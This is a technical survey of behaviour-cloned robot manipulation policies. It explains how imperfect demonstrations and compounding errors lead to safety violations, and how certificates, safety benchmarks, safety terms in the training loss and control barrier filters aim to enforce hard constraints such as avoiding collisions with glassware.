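# Certifying hard safety constraints on robot manipulation policies learned from imperfect demonstrations

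## Cloned robot policies, hard constraints and certificates

Behaviour cloning programs a robot by example. People carry out a task with the robot many times while a computer records the sensor readings and commands. Engineers then use supervised learning to train a neural network to output the action a demonstrator took in the same situation. The trained network is a cloned policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into the arm's next movements. Cloning has given robot arms dexterous skills that are very hard to program by hand, but nothing in the procedure rules out a collision, an excessive force or a spill. Researchers in control theory and robot learning try to address this with certificates, which are proved statements that a safety constraint holds, or holds with a stated probability, if the listed premises are true.

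### From demonstrations to actions

Demonstrations for robot arms often come from teleoperation, in which a person moves a small replica of the arm, or some other input device, and the robot follows. Each recording is a list of pairs, each containing an observation o_t and the action a_t that the person commanded at that moment. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) describes the simplest form of training, which pools all the pairs and searches for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable by maximising Σ log π(a_t | o_t). This sum has no term for safety around glasses, hands or liquids, so a policy scores higher for matching the demonstrators even where they were careless.

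The observation usually combines camera images with the arm's joint angles and the gripper's opening, though some policies take measured object positions instead of images. The action is typically a target, such as a set of joint angles or a hand pose, which a conventional low-level controller tracks.

Most current policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced at once. Lazzati and colleagues found that nearly every large robot policy since ACT, a chunking policy from 2023, works this way. *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?* (2026) compares policies with different chunk lengths, including a diffusion policy and a flow-matching policy with 16 steps each and a vision-language-action model with 8. The robot executes all or part of a chunk before the policy receives a new observation. If it executes all 16 steps, the last action is based on an image that is 15 steps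 old, which doesn't show whether someone has since moved a glass.

A diffusion policy starts from random noise in the shape of an action chunk and removes the noise in stages, guided by the current observation, until a plausible chunk remains. Different noise can lead to different chunks, so one observation may yield several reasonable motions. It is unclear how much the motions vary in practice. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) builds a safety method on this variation, but Lazzati and colleagues saw little of it in the policies they trained.

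A flow-matching policy also turns noise into a chunk, but its network learns a vector field, which gives a direction of travel at every point between the two. *ACG* (2025) describes training the network on blends of a demonstrated chunk A and noise ε, computed as τA + (1 − τ)ε for τ between 0 and 1. At run time the policy starts at the noise and follows the field in small steps.

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It usually builds on a model pretrained on images and text. This category overlaps with diffusion policies. In CogACT, which *LoLA* (2025) reviews, a vision-language model produces an internal summary of the scene and the instruction, and a diffusion model turns that summary into motion.

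All of these are large neural networks, and they share the weaknesses of learned policies in general listed in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026): they are hard for people to interpret, and they generalise poorly to situations unlike those in their training data.

In *RAIL*, Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024) had a Franka arm carry a bottle to a goal past delicate wine glasses and stacked blocks. They trained a diffusion policy on 75 teleoperated demonstrations to map joint positions, gripper position and object poses to desired joint angles. All 75 demonstrations were safe, but the policy on its own still broke the safety rules on the real arm.

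In a more realistic version of this example, which this report calls the bottle task, some demonstrators brushed a glass with the bottle and carried on, since the glass only wobbled and the bottle arrived. These are imperfect demonstrations, a term that covers examples that are noisy, inefficient, unsafe, or missing situations the robot will meet. The usual quality check would not catch the contact with the glass, because it tests only whether the demonstration completed the task.

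### What makes a constraint hard

A hard constraint is a condition that must hold at every step of a rollout (one complete attempt at the task), even if violating it would make the task more likely to succeed. If x_k is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step k, u_k is the action, and c is a function that is positive when the condition is violated, then the constraint is c(x_k, u_k) ≤ 0 for every k. In the bottle task, c could be one millimetre minus the gap between a glass and the nearest part of the arm or bottle.

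*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks hard constraint satisfaction as the highest level of safety. The lower levels have definitions that look similar but permit very different behaviour.

| Requirement | Condition | What it still permits in the bottle task |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | c(x_k, u_k) ≤ 0 at every step | No contact in any rollout |
| Limit on the probability of violation | Pr[c(x_k, u_k) ≤ 0] ≥ p | Contact, if it is rare enough |
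| Constraint on average cost | E[Σ cost(x_k, u_k)] ≤ d | Contact in some rollouts, if the average stays within d |
| Penalty in training | minimise task cost + λ · violation | Contact wherever it saves more than it costs |

The probability limit in the table applies to each step separately. If p is 0.999 and steps are independent, about 39% of 500-step rollouts would contain a violation. A limit on the probability of any violation in the whole rollout is a much stronger guarantee, and papers do not always make clear which of the two they use.

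Average cost has the same problem. In a simulated maze, Jung and colleagues ran a diffusion policy whose training data deliberately included collisions with the walls. Only about 5% of its time steps led to a collision, but 85% of its rollouts broke a safety condition (collision or speed limit) at least once. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) notes that an average-cost constraint becomes a hard constraint on every step when the cost counts only violations and the budget is zero.

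*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that in convex problems, a large enough linear penalty recovers the hard-constrained solution whenever one exists. But training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the training loss covers only the situations in the data. Jung and colleagues tested a related soft method in the maze, training a classifier to predict safety and using it to steer the diffusion policy's sampling. The share of rollouts that reached the goal without any violation rose only from 15% to 18%.

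### A glass, a hand and a liquid

The definition is easy to state. Whether anyone can write down the right c is another matter, and it depends on the harm.

The wine glass is the easy case because it needs only geometry. Even so, someone has to decide what counts as the robot, since the bottle is an object to touch until the gripper closes on it and is effectively part of the arm after that. Someone also has to choose between forbidding contact and forbidding damage. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 5 mm of movement for a bystander object, so a light brush can count as safe. Some of the careless demonstrations in the bottle task would pass by that standard. Policies also issue actions at discrete steps, while collisions happen in continuous time, so a check at each step can miss a bottle that clips a thin stem between steps.

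Pressing too hard on a hand is harder to express as a constraint. A minimum distance would forbid all contact, so a robot that hands things to people needs a constraint on force instead. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that this constraint should bound the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse (force accumulated over time). They explain that position is a poor substitute because if the controller aims for a point slightly inside a stiff surface, the arm pushes, and a small position error becomes a large force. The constraint is still hard, since force must stay below a limit at every moment, but it requires a force sensor or a trustworthy estimate, and a limit that can be justified. Fan and colleagues use 200 N, adapted from an industrial safety standard, but state that it is a stand-in for simulation and not a threshold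 for certifying hardware.

A robot normally cannot measure the liquid it might spill. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, can forbid spilling directly in 26 of their tasks because their simulator tracks the fluid. On a real table, engineers use a proxy such as tilt. Fan and colleagues limit the tilt of a carried object to 15°, but they switch the limit off for putting a bottle into a wine rack, which cannot be done upright. A tilt limit also misses sloshing, since an abrupt stop can spill liquid from a level glass. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, observe that a spill is a serious threat in an older adult's home but may not be in a factory, and that imitation learning has no agreed definition of safety.

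### Certificates and their premises

A certificate has the form "if these premises hold, the constraint holds". Moroncelli and Roveda prove one for the clearance between a point on the robot and a hazard. Before the robot executes a chunk of actions, their method predicts both positions at each step. It accepts the chunk only if the predicted clearance is at least δ + q, plus a margin that limits how fast the clearance may shrink. Here δ bounds the error in the robot's predicted position and q bounds the error in the hazard's.

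Clearance is a distance, so shifting either object by some amount changes it by at most that amount. The true clearance is therefore at least the predicted clearance minus δ minus q, which is at least zero. For example, if the predicted clearance is 5 cm and the arm may be off by up to 1 cm and the glass by up to 2 cm, at least 2 cm remain. If the camera has misplaced the glass by 6 cm, the algebra is still valid, but the assumed 2 cm error bound is false and the bottle may hit the glass.

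Similar premises recur in much of the literature:

- The obstacle positions are known, at least to within a stated error. Jung and colleagues located theirs with a depth camera and printed markers, and assumed that nothing moved.
- A model of the robot predicts its motion with bounded error. In *RAIL* part of that model is a maximum acceleration for each joint, which Jung and colleagues took from the demonstrations and enlarged slightly.
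- The robot starts in a safe state. The proof passes safety along from one moment to the next, and it needs something to pass along.
- The constraint captures the harm.

The last premise rarely appears in a theorem because it is not a mathematical statement. A proof that the tilt stays under 15° does not show that staying under 15° is safe.

Certificates differ from testing. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification, which proves that a system satisfies a specification, from falsification, which searches for a counterexample. A search that finds no counterexample is encouraging but proves nothing about untested runs. Statistical certificates fall between the two, because they use test runs and depend on assumptions about how those runs relate to later ones.

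### Staying safe later, not only now

A robot can satisfy the constraint now and still be unable to keep satisfying it. An arm that is 3 cm from a glass and needs 5 cm to brake has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision.

Control theorists deal with this through control-invariant sets, which a robot can always stay inside once it has entered. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) defines a safe control-invariant set as a set C that contains no failure state and in which every state x has some available action u such that the next state f(x, u) is also in C. The simplest example for the bottle task is the set of all states in which the arm is at rest and clear of the glasses, since the action "stay put" keeps it there, provided nobody moves a glass into it. Many robots can reach a set of this kind through a braking sequence.

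A safety filter checks the policy's proposed action and replaces it when it could lead to a violation. One common design limits how quickly the safety margin may shrink, and another computes every position the arm could occupy and keeps a stopping maneuver available. Both need support from the rest of the system, which *Physical AI* (2026) lists as fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the robot can perform, and a fallback for when the computation fails.

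The filter suits imperfect demonstrations because its proof need not assume anything about how good the policy is. A demonstrator who brushed a glass does not invalidate the proof, unless one of its premises was estimated from the demonstrations. But a policy that often heads for the glasses triggers many corrections, which interfere with the task. Moroncelli and Roveda found that a large correction can leave the robot somewhere the policy has no data for, where it stalls.

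### Safe success

A robot that stalls or never moves satisfies a collision constraint, which is a problem when measuring safety. Peng and colleagues tested three general-purpose policies on tasks they had not been trained on. The policies were free of violations in 78–83% of rollouts but completed the task in at most 1.8%. The robot never touched a relevant object in between half and four-fifths of the violation-free rollouts.

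A high task success rate does not show that a policy is safe. Fan and colleagues found that fifteen policies with average success above 90% on a standard set of tabletop tasks each broke a safety rule in 18–28% of their rollouts.

Safe success is the share of rollouts that complete the task without ever violating a constraint. In a simulated pick-and-place task, Jung and colleagues measured 78% success and 58% safe success for a diffusion policy. With their filter, success fell to 68% and safe success rose to 68%.

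The same experiment also shows why safe success should not be the only metric. The filter stopped ACT from colliding but lowered its safe success from 62% to 58%, so a ranking on safe success alone would favour the unfiltered policy. If the constraint is hard, the violation rate has to come first, and safe success can then be used to choose among the systems that pass.

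## How imperfect demonstrations lead to unsafe behaviour

A cloned policy can hit a wine glass because it copied a demonstrator who hit one, or because it drifted into a situation the demonstrations didn't cover. Careful demonstrators can prevent the first kind of collision but can do much less about drift, which starts from small errors in the cloning itself, and their care can even make it worse.

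### Four kinds of imperfection

People sometimes issue commands they did not intend. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey) gives the examples of pressing the wrong joystick button and delays in the teleoperation interface. It models a recorded action as a = a* + ε, where a* is the intended action and ε is an error that can vary with the situation. A network trained on squared error outputs the average action for a situation, so errors in random directions partly cancel. If 25 similar examples each miss by about 5 mm in random directions, their average misses by about 1 mm. A diffusion policy learns the spread of the actions as well as their average, so it may reproduce the 5 mm errors. Neither kind of training removes a systematic error. If interface lag makes every demonstrator turn too late, the policy will also turn too late.

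Averaging good demonstrations can also produce a bad action. If half the demonstrators pass to the left of a glass and half to the right, the average path goes through the glass. Diffusion and flow-matching policies can avoid this by generating a path on one side.

Detours and pauses are inefficient but break no rule. They still matter for safety because a longer path past the glasses gives the policy more steps in which to go wrong, and because pauses are hard to copy. Lazzati and colleagues found an example in a simulated drawer-opening task, where the demonstrators stopped at the handle for several steps before pulling. The scene hardly changes during such a pause, so a policy that receives only the current observation cannot tell how long it has waited. If the demonstrators always wait ten steps, the training data contain ten examples of waiting and one of moving in what looks like the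 same situation. The policy therefore moves with probability 1/11 at each step, and it moves too early about 61% of the time. In the bottle task, it could open the gripper before the bottle stands firmly.

Demonstrations that violate the constraint are the most direct cause of unsafe behaviour. If the robot brushes a glass in a fifth of the recordings, a policy that reproduces the demonstrations perfectly will brush a glass in about a fifth of its rollouts. More recordings of the same quality won't lower that rate. The violations are also misleading evidence for any method that tries to infer the constraint from the demonstrations.

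Finally, the demonstrations may leave out situations the robot will face. Skilled demonstrators keep the bottle well clear of the glasses, so they never show how to back away when it is 5 mm from one. The table may also have had two glasses during recording but have three when the robot goes to work. The network still outputs an action in these situations, but no example supports it. A safety filter's corrections can also move the robot into situations the demonstrations don't cover. Fixing the other imperfections makes coverage worse, because cleaner and safer demonstrations contain fewer recoveries.

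### Small errors that grow

Even if all the demonstrations in the bottle task were flawless, the cloned policy would not match them exactly. Let e(t) be the distance at step t between where the robot is and where the demonstrator would have been. We can then ask how one more step under the cloned policy changes e(t).

Part of the new distance comes from the old one. The robot and the demonstrator are in slightly different states, and the cloned policy moves the robot differently from each. If a gap between two states can grow by at most a factor L in one step, this part is at most L·e(t). The rest comes from imperfect copying. Even from the demonstrator's exact state, the cloned policy would land up to some distance d from where the demonstrator landed. In the worst case the two parts add up:

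e(t+1) = L·e(t) + d

Starting from e(0) = 0, the distance after n steps is d(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), which equals d(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) when L is not 1. With d = 1 mm:

| L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 mm | 4.5 mm | 4.9 mm |
| 1.0 | 5 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| 1.2 | 7.4 mm | 26 mm | 187 mm |

With L = 0.8, the error never exceeds 5 mm, however long the rollout, but with L = 1.2 it reaches 187 mm after one second at 20 actions per second.

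Training reduces d, and a test on held-out demonstrations measures d. Neither provides much information about L, which depends on how the policy reacts slightly off the demonstrated path, where flawless demonstrations contain no data. A low test error is therefore poor evidence of safety. If the demonstrator left 10 mm between the bottle and the glass and L = 1.2, the error exceeds that margin on the seventh step. Halving d, which might take much more data, delays this only to the ninth step.

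The recursion gives an upper bound on error, and real policies often do better. Lazzati and colleagues assume that neither the robot nor the policy amplifies differences on its own, but the two effects add, so L = 2 and the bound doubles at each step. Under this bound, a 1 mm error could grow to about a kilometre in 20 steps, which is far beyond the reach of any robot arm. The bound helps explain how cloning can fail but does not predict how often it will.

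### When the growth is exponential

Whether L exceeds 1 depends on the robot, the policy and the data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) starts from two worst-case results proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz and co-authors). It defines compounding as exponential if the error over a T-step rollout is at least Cᵀ times the error on the demonstrator's states, for some C > 1.

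Both results use a notion of stability in which two copies of a system, started in different states and given the same commands, converge exponentially, and the effect of any difference in their commands also fades. An arm whose low-level controller tracks commanded positions behaves roughly like this, because it ends up near the commanded position wherever it starts.

One result covers systems that are stable both on their own and under the demonstrator's control. Even for some of these systems, cloning fails exponentially if the learner outputs a smooth policy that reacts only to the current state and whose randomness, if any, does not depend on the state. The cloned policy destabilises the system through its own feedback. The other result drops the requirement that the system is stable without a controller. For some of these systems, every learning algorithm fails exponentially if it has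 only the demonstrator's ordinary recordings.

These results concern the worst case in a family of systems, so they don't show that pouring wine or stacking blocks is among the bad cases. But they do rule out a general theorem that accurately cloning a stable demonstrator gives an accurate rollout.

The result for stable systems does not apply to action chunking, because a policy that executes several actions per observation does not react at every step. During a chunk it gets no feedback and so cannot amplify an error, while the low-level controller multiplies the error by a factor ρ < 1 at each step. In a simplified picture, each new chunk multiplies the error by some fixed factor, and ℓ steps of tracking multiply it by ρ^ℓ. With ρ = 0.8, offsetting a fivefold amplification takes chunks of 8 steps, and offsetting a fiftyfold amplification takes only 18. Zhang and colleagues prove rigorously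 that once the executed chunk is longer than a threshold that grows logarithmically, the rollout error is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrator's states, however long the rollout.

The robot has to execute the chunk for this to work, because predicting 16 actions and executing only one leaves the feedback loop unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated task of assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, using demonstrations from a trained, deterministic policy with full knowledge of the state. Executing longer chunks raised the success rate considerably, even though there were no human pauses or hidden variables for chunking to help with. In a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, chunking was disastrous.

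The theorem's premises may not hold for a robot arm near glassware. The theorem needs the whole system to be stable, but position control stabilizes only the arm. If the arm knocks over a glass, the glass stays down even after the arm returns to its path. The theorem also assumes that each predicted chunk is what a stable policy would do in some simulated version of the system. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a structural assumption and suggest that training might have to enforce it.

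Their other remedy is to add random noise to the commands the robot executes during the demonstration, while recording the commands the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the recordings include the expert's corrections, which flawless demonstrations lack. Under smoothness assumptions, and if the system is stable under the expert's control, the rollout error is at most proportional to T/σ² times the training error, where T is the length of the rollout and σ is the size of the noise. This bound grows linearly with T instead of exponentially.

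In the running-robot simulation, policies trained on the intended commands improved, while policies trained on the noisy commands that the robot executed failed badly. Noise in the robot's motion can therefore help cloning, but including that noise in the recorded actions can ruin it. Zhang and colleagues also prove that recording only noisy rollouts leaves an error that more data cannot remove, so they mix noisy and clean rollouts. Their method did about as well as DAgger and DART, two established methods that collect expert data over several rounds.

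Contact is a problem for this theorem too, because the forces on a bottle change abruptly rather than smoothly when it touches a glass. Adding noise also means shaking an arm that holds an open bottle, which is an unattractive way to collect data. Zhang and colleagues say that uniform noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous tasks.

These theorems bound how far the robot strays from a safe path. Their error measure J is the expected sum of squared deviations over the rollout, with each step capped at 1. If a rollout ever strays by more than a margin m (with m below 1), its sum exceeds m², so the probability of that is at most J/m². If the demonstrator always stays at least m away from the glasses, this bounds the probability of a collision. A safety certificate would also need the constants in the bound on J, which depend on how stable the robot is and how sharply the policy reacts.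 The second is very hard to establish for a large network reading camera images.

### Acting on old observations

Stability doesn't fully explain why chunking works. In August 2026 Lazzati and colleagues compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. If chunking works because it makes fewer decisions, a delayed policy shouldn't help.

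It does benefit, in some settings as much as chunking. The table gives success rates for diffusion policies on LIBERO and Robomimic, two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, using the best chunk length and the best delay for each.

| Tasks | Current observation only | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
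| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay roughly matches chunking on LIBERO but falls short on Robomimic, especially on the Tool Hang task. Lazzati and colleagues also tested a real Franka arm on three pick-and-place tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task and 50 rollouts per method. There too, the fixed delay beat the policy that used only the current observation but did not in general match chunking. A policy that picks a random delay at each step matched chunking on the real arm and nearly everywhere in simulation. They think this is because a chunking policy learns to predict each action from many different past observations and so acts like an ensemble of predictors.

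Acting on an old observation helps limit compounding errors because the robot had accumulated less error when the observation was taken, so the observation looks more like the training data. Lazzati and colleagues prove that chunks and delays of length k reduce the worst-case growth over H steps by the same amount, from 2^H to (k+1)^(H/k), provided the policy predicts the demonstrator's future actions accurately. For a 100-step rollout and k = 10, the factor drops from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁰, which is still far too large for a useful guarantee. They add that for arms under absolute position control, the loss grows only with the square of the rollout length, which is much closer to how real arms behave.

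All of these experiments measured task success, and none counted collisions. A delayed policy has the same safety weakness as a long chunk because it still bases each new action on an old observation. At 50–60 actions per second, delayed policies also no longer matched chunking.

### How often success is unsafe

In theory, even flawless demonstrations might not be enough to make a policy safe, and two benchmarks from 2026 indicate roughly how large the problem is. One measures safety violations in policies trained in the usual way, and the other controls the demonstrations.

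SafeVLA-Bench, from Fan and colleagues, leaves existing simulated tasks unchanged and checks recorded rollouts against eight kinds of rule, including rules on contact force, displaced objects, tilt and self-collision. Fan and colleagues ran 18 policies on LIBERO's tabletop tasks, with 800 rollouts each, and nine on RoboCasa-365's kitchen tasks, with 900 each. Some policies were run on both, so there were 24 distinct policies, nearly all trained by imitation.

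On average, 19.6% of successful rollouts on LIBERO broke a rule. On RoboCasa-365 the average was 45.9%, with individual policies ranging from 38% to 56%. More capable policies were not much safer. Among five kitchen policies tested on the same starting conditions, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of all rollouts without a violation stayed between 49% and 52%.

The numbers depend heavily on the thresholds, as one would expect:

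| Rules applied | Unsafe share of successes, LIBERO | Unsafe share of successes, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| Default (200 N, 5 mm displacement, 15° tilt) | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit lowered to 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit raised to 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| All limits relaxed (500 N, 50 mm, 30°, double joint torque) | 2.4% | 19.0% |

Under the loosest rules, the problem nearly disappears on LIBERO, but almost a fifth of successes in the kitchens still involve a push above 500 N, a large displacement, a steep tilt or a self-collision. It is hard to know how far to trust the forces, because most excess forces on LIBERO last a single step, and Fan and colleagues warn that such peaks are partly simulator artefacts. When they counted only forces that stayed above 200 N for two consecutive steps, 26–46% of the kitchen successes remained unsafe. In a small trial on a real low-cost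 arm, they found violations in 4 of 26 successful rollouts. This sample is too small to estimate a rate, but it suggests that the simulator does not account for the whole effect.

The tasks themselves may cause some of the violations. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a rule. The task may be impossible without firm contact, or the demonstrators may all have done it roughly. Scoring the policies' rollouts cannot distinguish between these explanations, or show what share of all violations the policies copied from the demonstrations and what share came from drift.

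*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating them, because its demonstrations are collision-free by construction. A person specifies a few key poses relative to the target object, a motion planner with access to the exact geometry computes a collision-free path through them, and people screen the results. This produced 19,664 demonstrations for 40 tasks. The full benchmark has 75 tasks in five groups: grasping, interacting with a person, avoiding obstacles on a table, avoiding a hand that holds an object, and refusing dangerous instructions. Each group has three levels of difficulty, and the training data excludes the hardest level and the whole group on dangerous instructions.

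Of the eight vision-language-action policies fine-tuned on these demonstrations, π0.5 performed best overall. It succeeded in 58% of rollouts at the easiest level of tabletop avoidance and in 51% at the hardest level of avoiding a hand with an object. Any violation ends the rollout and counts as a failure, so every reported success is safe, and the results can't be compared with SafeVLA-Bench on the share of successes that are unsafe.

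At the easiest tabletop level, with familiar obstacles, π0.5 collided in 2.7% of rollouts even though it had trained on thousands of collision-free demonstrations. Its earlier pretraining data came from elsewhere, so we can't completely rule out that it copied collisions from there. At the hardest level of hand avoidance, with objects and hand postures absent from the training data, it collided in 10.0% of rollouts. The planner, which knew the geometry, never collided in that setting and succeeded in 87% of cases.

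Ten times as much data reduced collisions only modestly. With 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500, π0.5 collided in 12.7% of those rollouts. If each figure comes from the benchmark's usual 150 rollouts per level, that is 19 collisions with 50 demonstrations and 15 with 500, a difference that could easily be chance. The slow improvement would follow from the recursion if more of the same data reduces d and leaves L mostly unchanged, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

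The evidence that gaps in demonstration coverage cause unsafe behaviour is mixed. When Cui and colleagues introduced unseen objects at the easiest tabletop level, collisions rose only from 2.7% to 3.3%, but rearranging the objects raised them to 6.3%. When they removed all the obstacles in an exploratory test, π0.5 went straight to the target instead of copying the detours in its training data, so it had learned something about obstacles beyond a fixed path. But its training data always included obstacles to avoid, so these results probably understate how badly a policy trained on empty tables would do.

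Most failures in LIBERO-Safety were harmless. Policies stopped, oscillated until time ran out, or picked up the wrong bowl. In SafeVLA-Bench, by contrast, 58% of failed rollouts broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. The benchmarks define violations differently, and LIBERO-Safety ends a rollout at the first violation, so it is unclear whether the results conflict.

### Changing the data or the training loss

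Because the training loss does not account for safety, several methods change the loss or the data. These changes reduce violations or improve performance, but none of the methods provides a safety certificate, for reasons that differ between them.

SAFE-GIL, which Ciftci and colleagues published in 2024, is an earlier method related to noise injection. It deliberately pushes the system towards dangerous states during demonstrations, rather than adding random noise, so that the expert has to show how to recover. The extra examples therefore cover the states where mistakes are most dangerous. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, cite it among methods that rely on the expert being safe. This limits its use in the bottle task, where some demonstrators think a wobbling glass is fine. Even with a safe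 expert, the policy only approximates the recoveries, so the approximation error d remains near the glass.

Fan and colleagues used their benchmark's labels to make an already trained policy, π0.5, safer. From 1,600 of its rollouts they built 607 pairs that started identically and both succeeded, one safely and one not, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Averaged over three training runs, the share of test rollouts without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The method takes few resources and is useful because ordinary success labels cannot distinguish the two rollouts in a pair. About one rollout in eleven still had a violation, even though the test tasks came from the same set as the training pairs.

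Sagheb and Losey's counterfactual behaviour cloning deals with noisy and inefficient demonstrations by treating each recorded action as a hint and letting the policy choose any action within a radius Δ of it. For every pair (s, a), the loss is the sum over nearby actions a′ of −R(s, a′)·log π(a′ | s), where R is the policy's own probability for a′, rescaled to sum to 1 within the radius. Minimising this loss pushes the policy towards a single action within the radius. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the chosen actions tend to be consistent between neighbouring states, which smooths out the noise.

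With Δ = 0 this is ordinary behaviour cloning. If Δ is very large, any consistent policy minimises the loss, including one that ignores the demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey recommend setting Δ between 0.2 and 0.5 for actions scaled to a unit sphere, with larger values for less skilled teachers. They had 20 people use a joystick to teach a real Franka arm to play air hockey, and retrained each method 50 times on samples of the combined data. Policies trained with their method hit the puck more often than those trained with ordinary cloning or with two other methods designed for noisy demonstrations.

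The study measured hits, distance and time, so it is evidence of skill but not of safety. The method could even lead a policy to violate a hard constraint, because its loss does not distinguish safe actions inside the radius from unsafe ones. If a careful demonstrator passes close to a glass, a simpler path that clips it may score just as well. The method also assumes that all the demonstrators intend the same correct behaviour, so it does not correct the error of those who brush the glass because it is quicker.

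Cao and colleagues put safety into the loss explicitly, and allow for an expert that is sometimes unsafe. They minimise

‖π(y) − π_expert(x)‖² − λ·log p(next state is safe)

where y is what the policy observes, x is the full state, and λ sets the weight of safety. A state counts as safe if some sequence of actions leads from it to the goal without a violation. Nobody can compute that set for a complicated system, so a classifier learns p from labelled runs, and a second network learns to predict the next state.

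Cao and colleagues label every state in a successful run safe, because the run reached the goal from there. A state in a failed run is ambiguous, since the car may have been safe until the last corner. They therefore drop a failed-run state if it lies between nearby states known to be safe, and label the rest unsafe.

The method was tested on simulated car racing, where the expert drives close to the limit. When the policy had to drive from camera images and velocity measurements, the version with the safety term completed 50 consecutive laps after about 80 rounds of training, while the baseline without it never completed more than ten. The laps took 5.7 seconds on average, against 4.8 for the expert. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tests always started from the same position and training stopped when the policy had done best on those tests. Training was also unstable,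 and success varied a lot from one round to the next.

The method labels every state in a run as safe if the run reaches the goal. This is reasonable on a race track, because a car that hits the wall normally doesn't finish its lap. In the bottle task, however, a bottle that brushes a glass usually arrives anyway, so the contact would be labelled safe and the classifier would learn that touching glasses is allowed. Using the method for this task would require detecting contacts separately.

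This remedy comes closest to a hard constraint. Cao and colleagues point out that if the classifier were always right and output only 0 or 1, the penalty for an unsafe state would be infinite and the safety term would enforce safety strictly. With a learned classifier the penalty is finite, so the policy can incur some of it in exchange for imitating the expert more closely. The safety term also acts only during training, so nothing checks the policy network's actions once the car is driving.

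## Barrier functions that correct each action

A barrier filter acts while the robot is running, unlike a safety term in the training loss. If a command would move the gripper towards a glass too quickly, the filter replaces it with the closest command that keeps the approach slow enough.

### The barrier condition

The filter needs a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is non-negative when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For a gripper near a glass, h can be the distance between them minus a safety margin.

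A rule that h must never decrease would keep the gripper safe, but then it could never move towards the glass at all. A rule that applies only at h = 0 would come too late, because the gripper might arrive there at full speed. The barrier condition is a compromise:

dh/dt ≥ −a·h

Here a is a positive constant. The gap may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it.

This condition keeps h from going negative because it prevents e^(at)·h(t) from decreasing. Its derivative is e^(at)·(dh/dt + a·h), which is never negative under the condition. So e^(at)·h(t) never drops below its starting value h(0), and h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−at). If h(0) ≥ 0, h stays non-negative at all later times. If the robot starts with h below zero, this lower bound rises towards zero, bringing h back towards zero.

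If a gripper is 15 cm from a glass and the margin is 5 cm, h is 10 cm. With a set to 2 per second, h may fall by at most 0.2 m/s, so the filter cuts a proposed approach speed of 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s. At 10 cm from the glass the limit is 0.1 m/s, and the gripper never quite reaches the margin. Increasing a lets the robot brake later and harder. If the gripper approaches at 0.5 m/s, the filter starts to slow it 30 cm from the glass when a is 2 per second, but only 10 cm from the glass when a is 10 per second.

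The same condition works for any constraint that a smooth function can express. With a tilt limit of 15°, h is 15° minus the tilt, and a bottle tilted at 10° may tip further at no more than 10° per second.

### The closest permitted command

Many commands usually satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the policy's command by solving a quadratic program at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −a·h(x), with u within the robot's limits

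The robot moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, so the left side of the constraint is dh/dt. If the policy's command already satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, in the gripper example, the filter removes only the excess speed towards the glass. If the command is 0.5 m/s towards the glass and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the glass to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the gripper moves past the glass.

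The program may have no solution, in which case the proof above fails. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) excludes this case by defining h as a control barrier function only if, at every state, some input within the robot's limits satisfies the condition.

A valid barrier can still leave the robot stuck. If the target is directly behind the glass and the policy aims straight at it, the command has no sideways part, so the gripper creeps up to the margin and stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterises such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops, for controllers that would always reach their goal without a filter. Imperfect demonstrations make this more likely. If the demonstrators brushed the glass, the policy has learned a path through the margin and will keep commanding motion that the filter blocks.

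### Many links and one hand

Every part of a real arm must avoid the glass, not just the gripper. Cloned policies often command only the motion of the hand, and an operational space controller computes joint motions that produce it. A motion that keeps the hand clear of the glass can therefore still swing the forearm into it.

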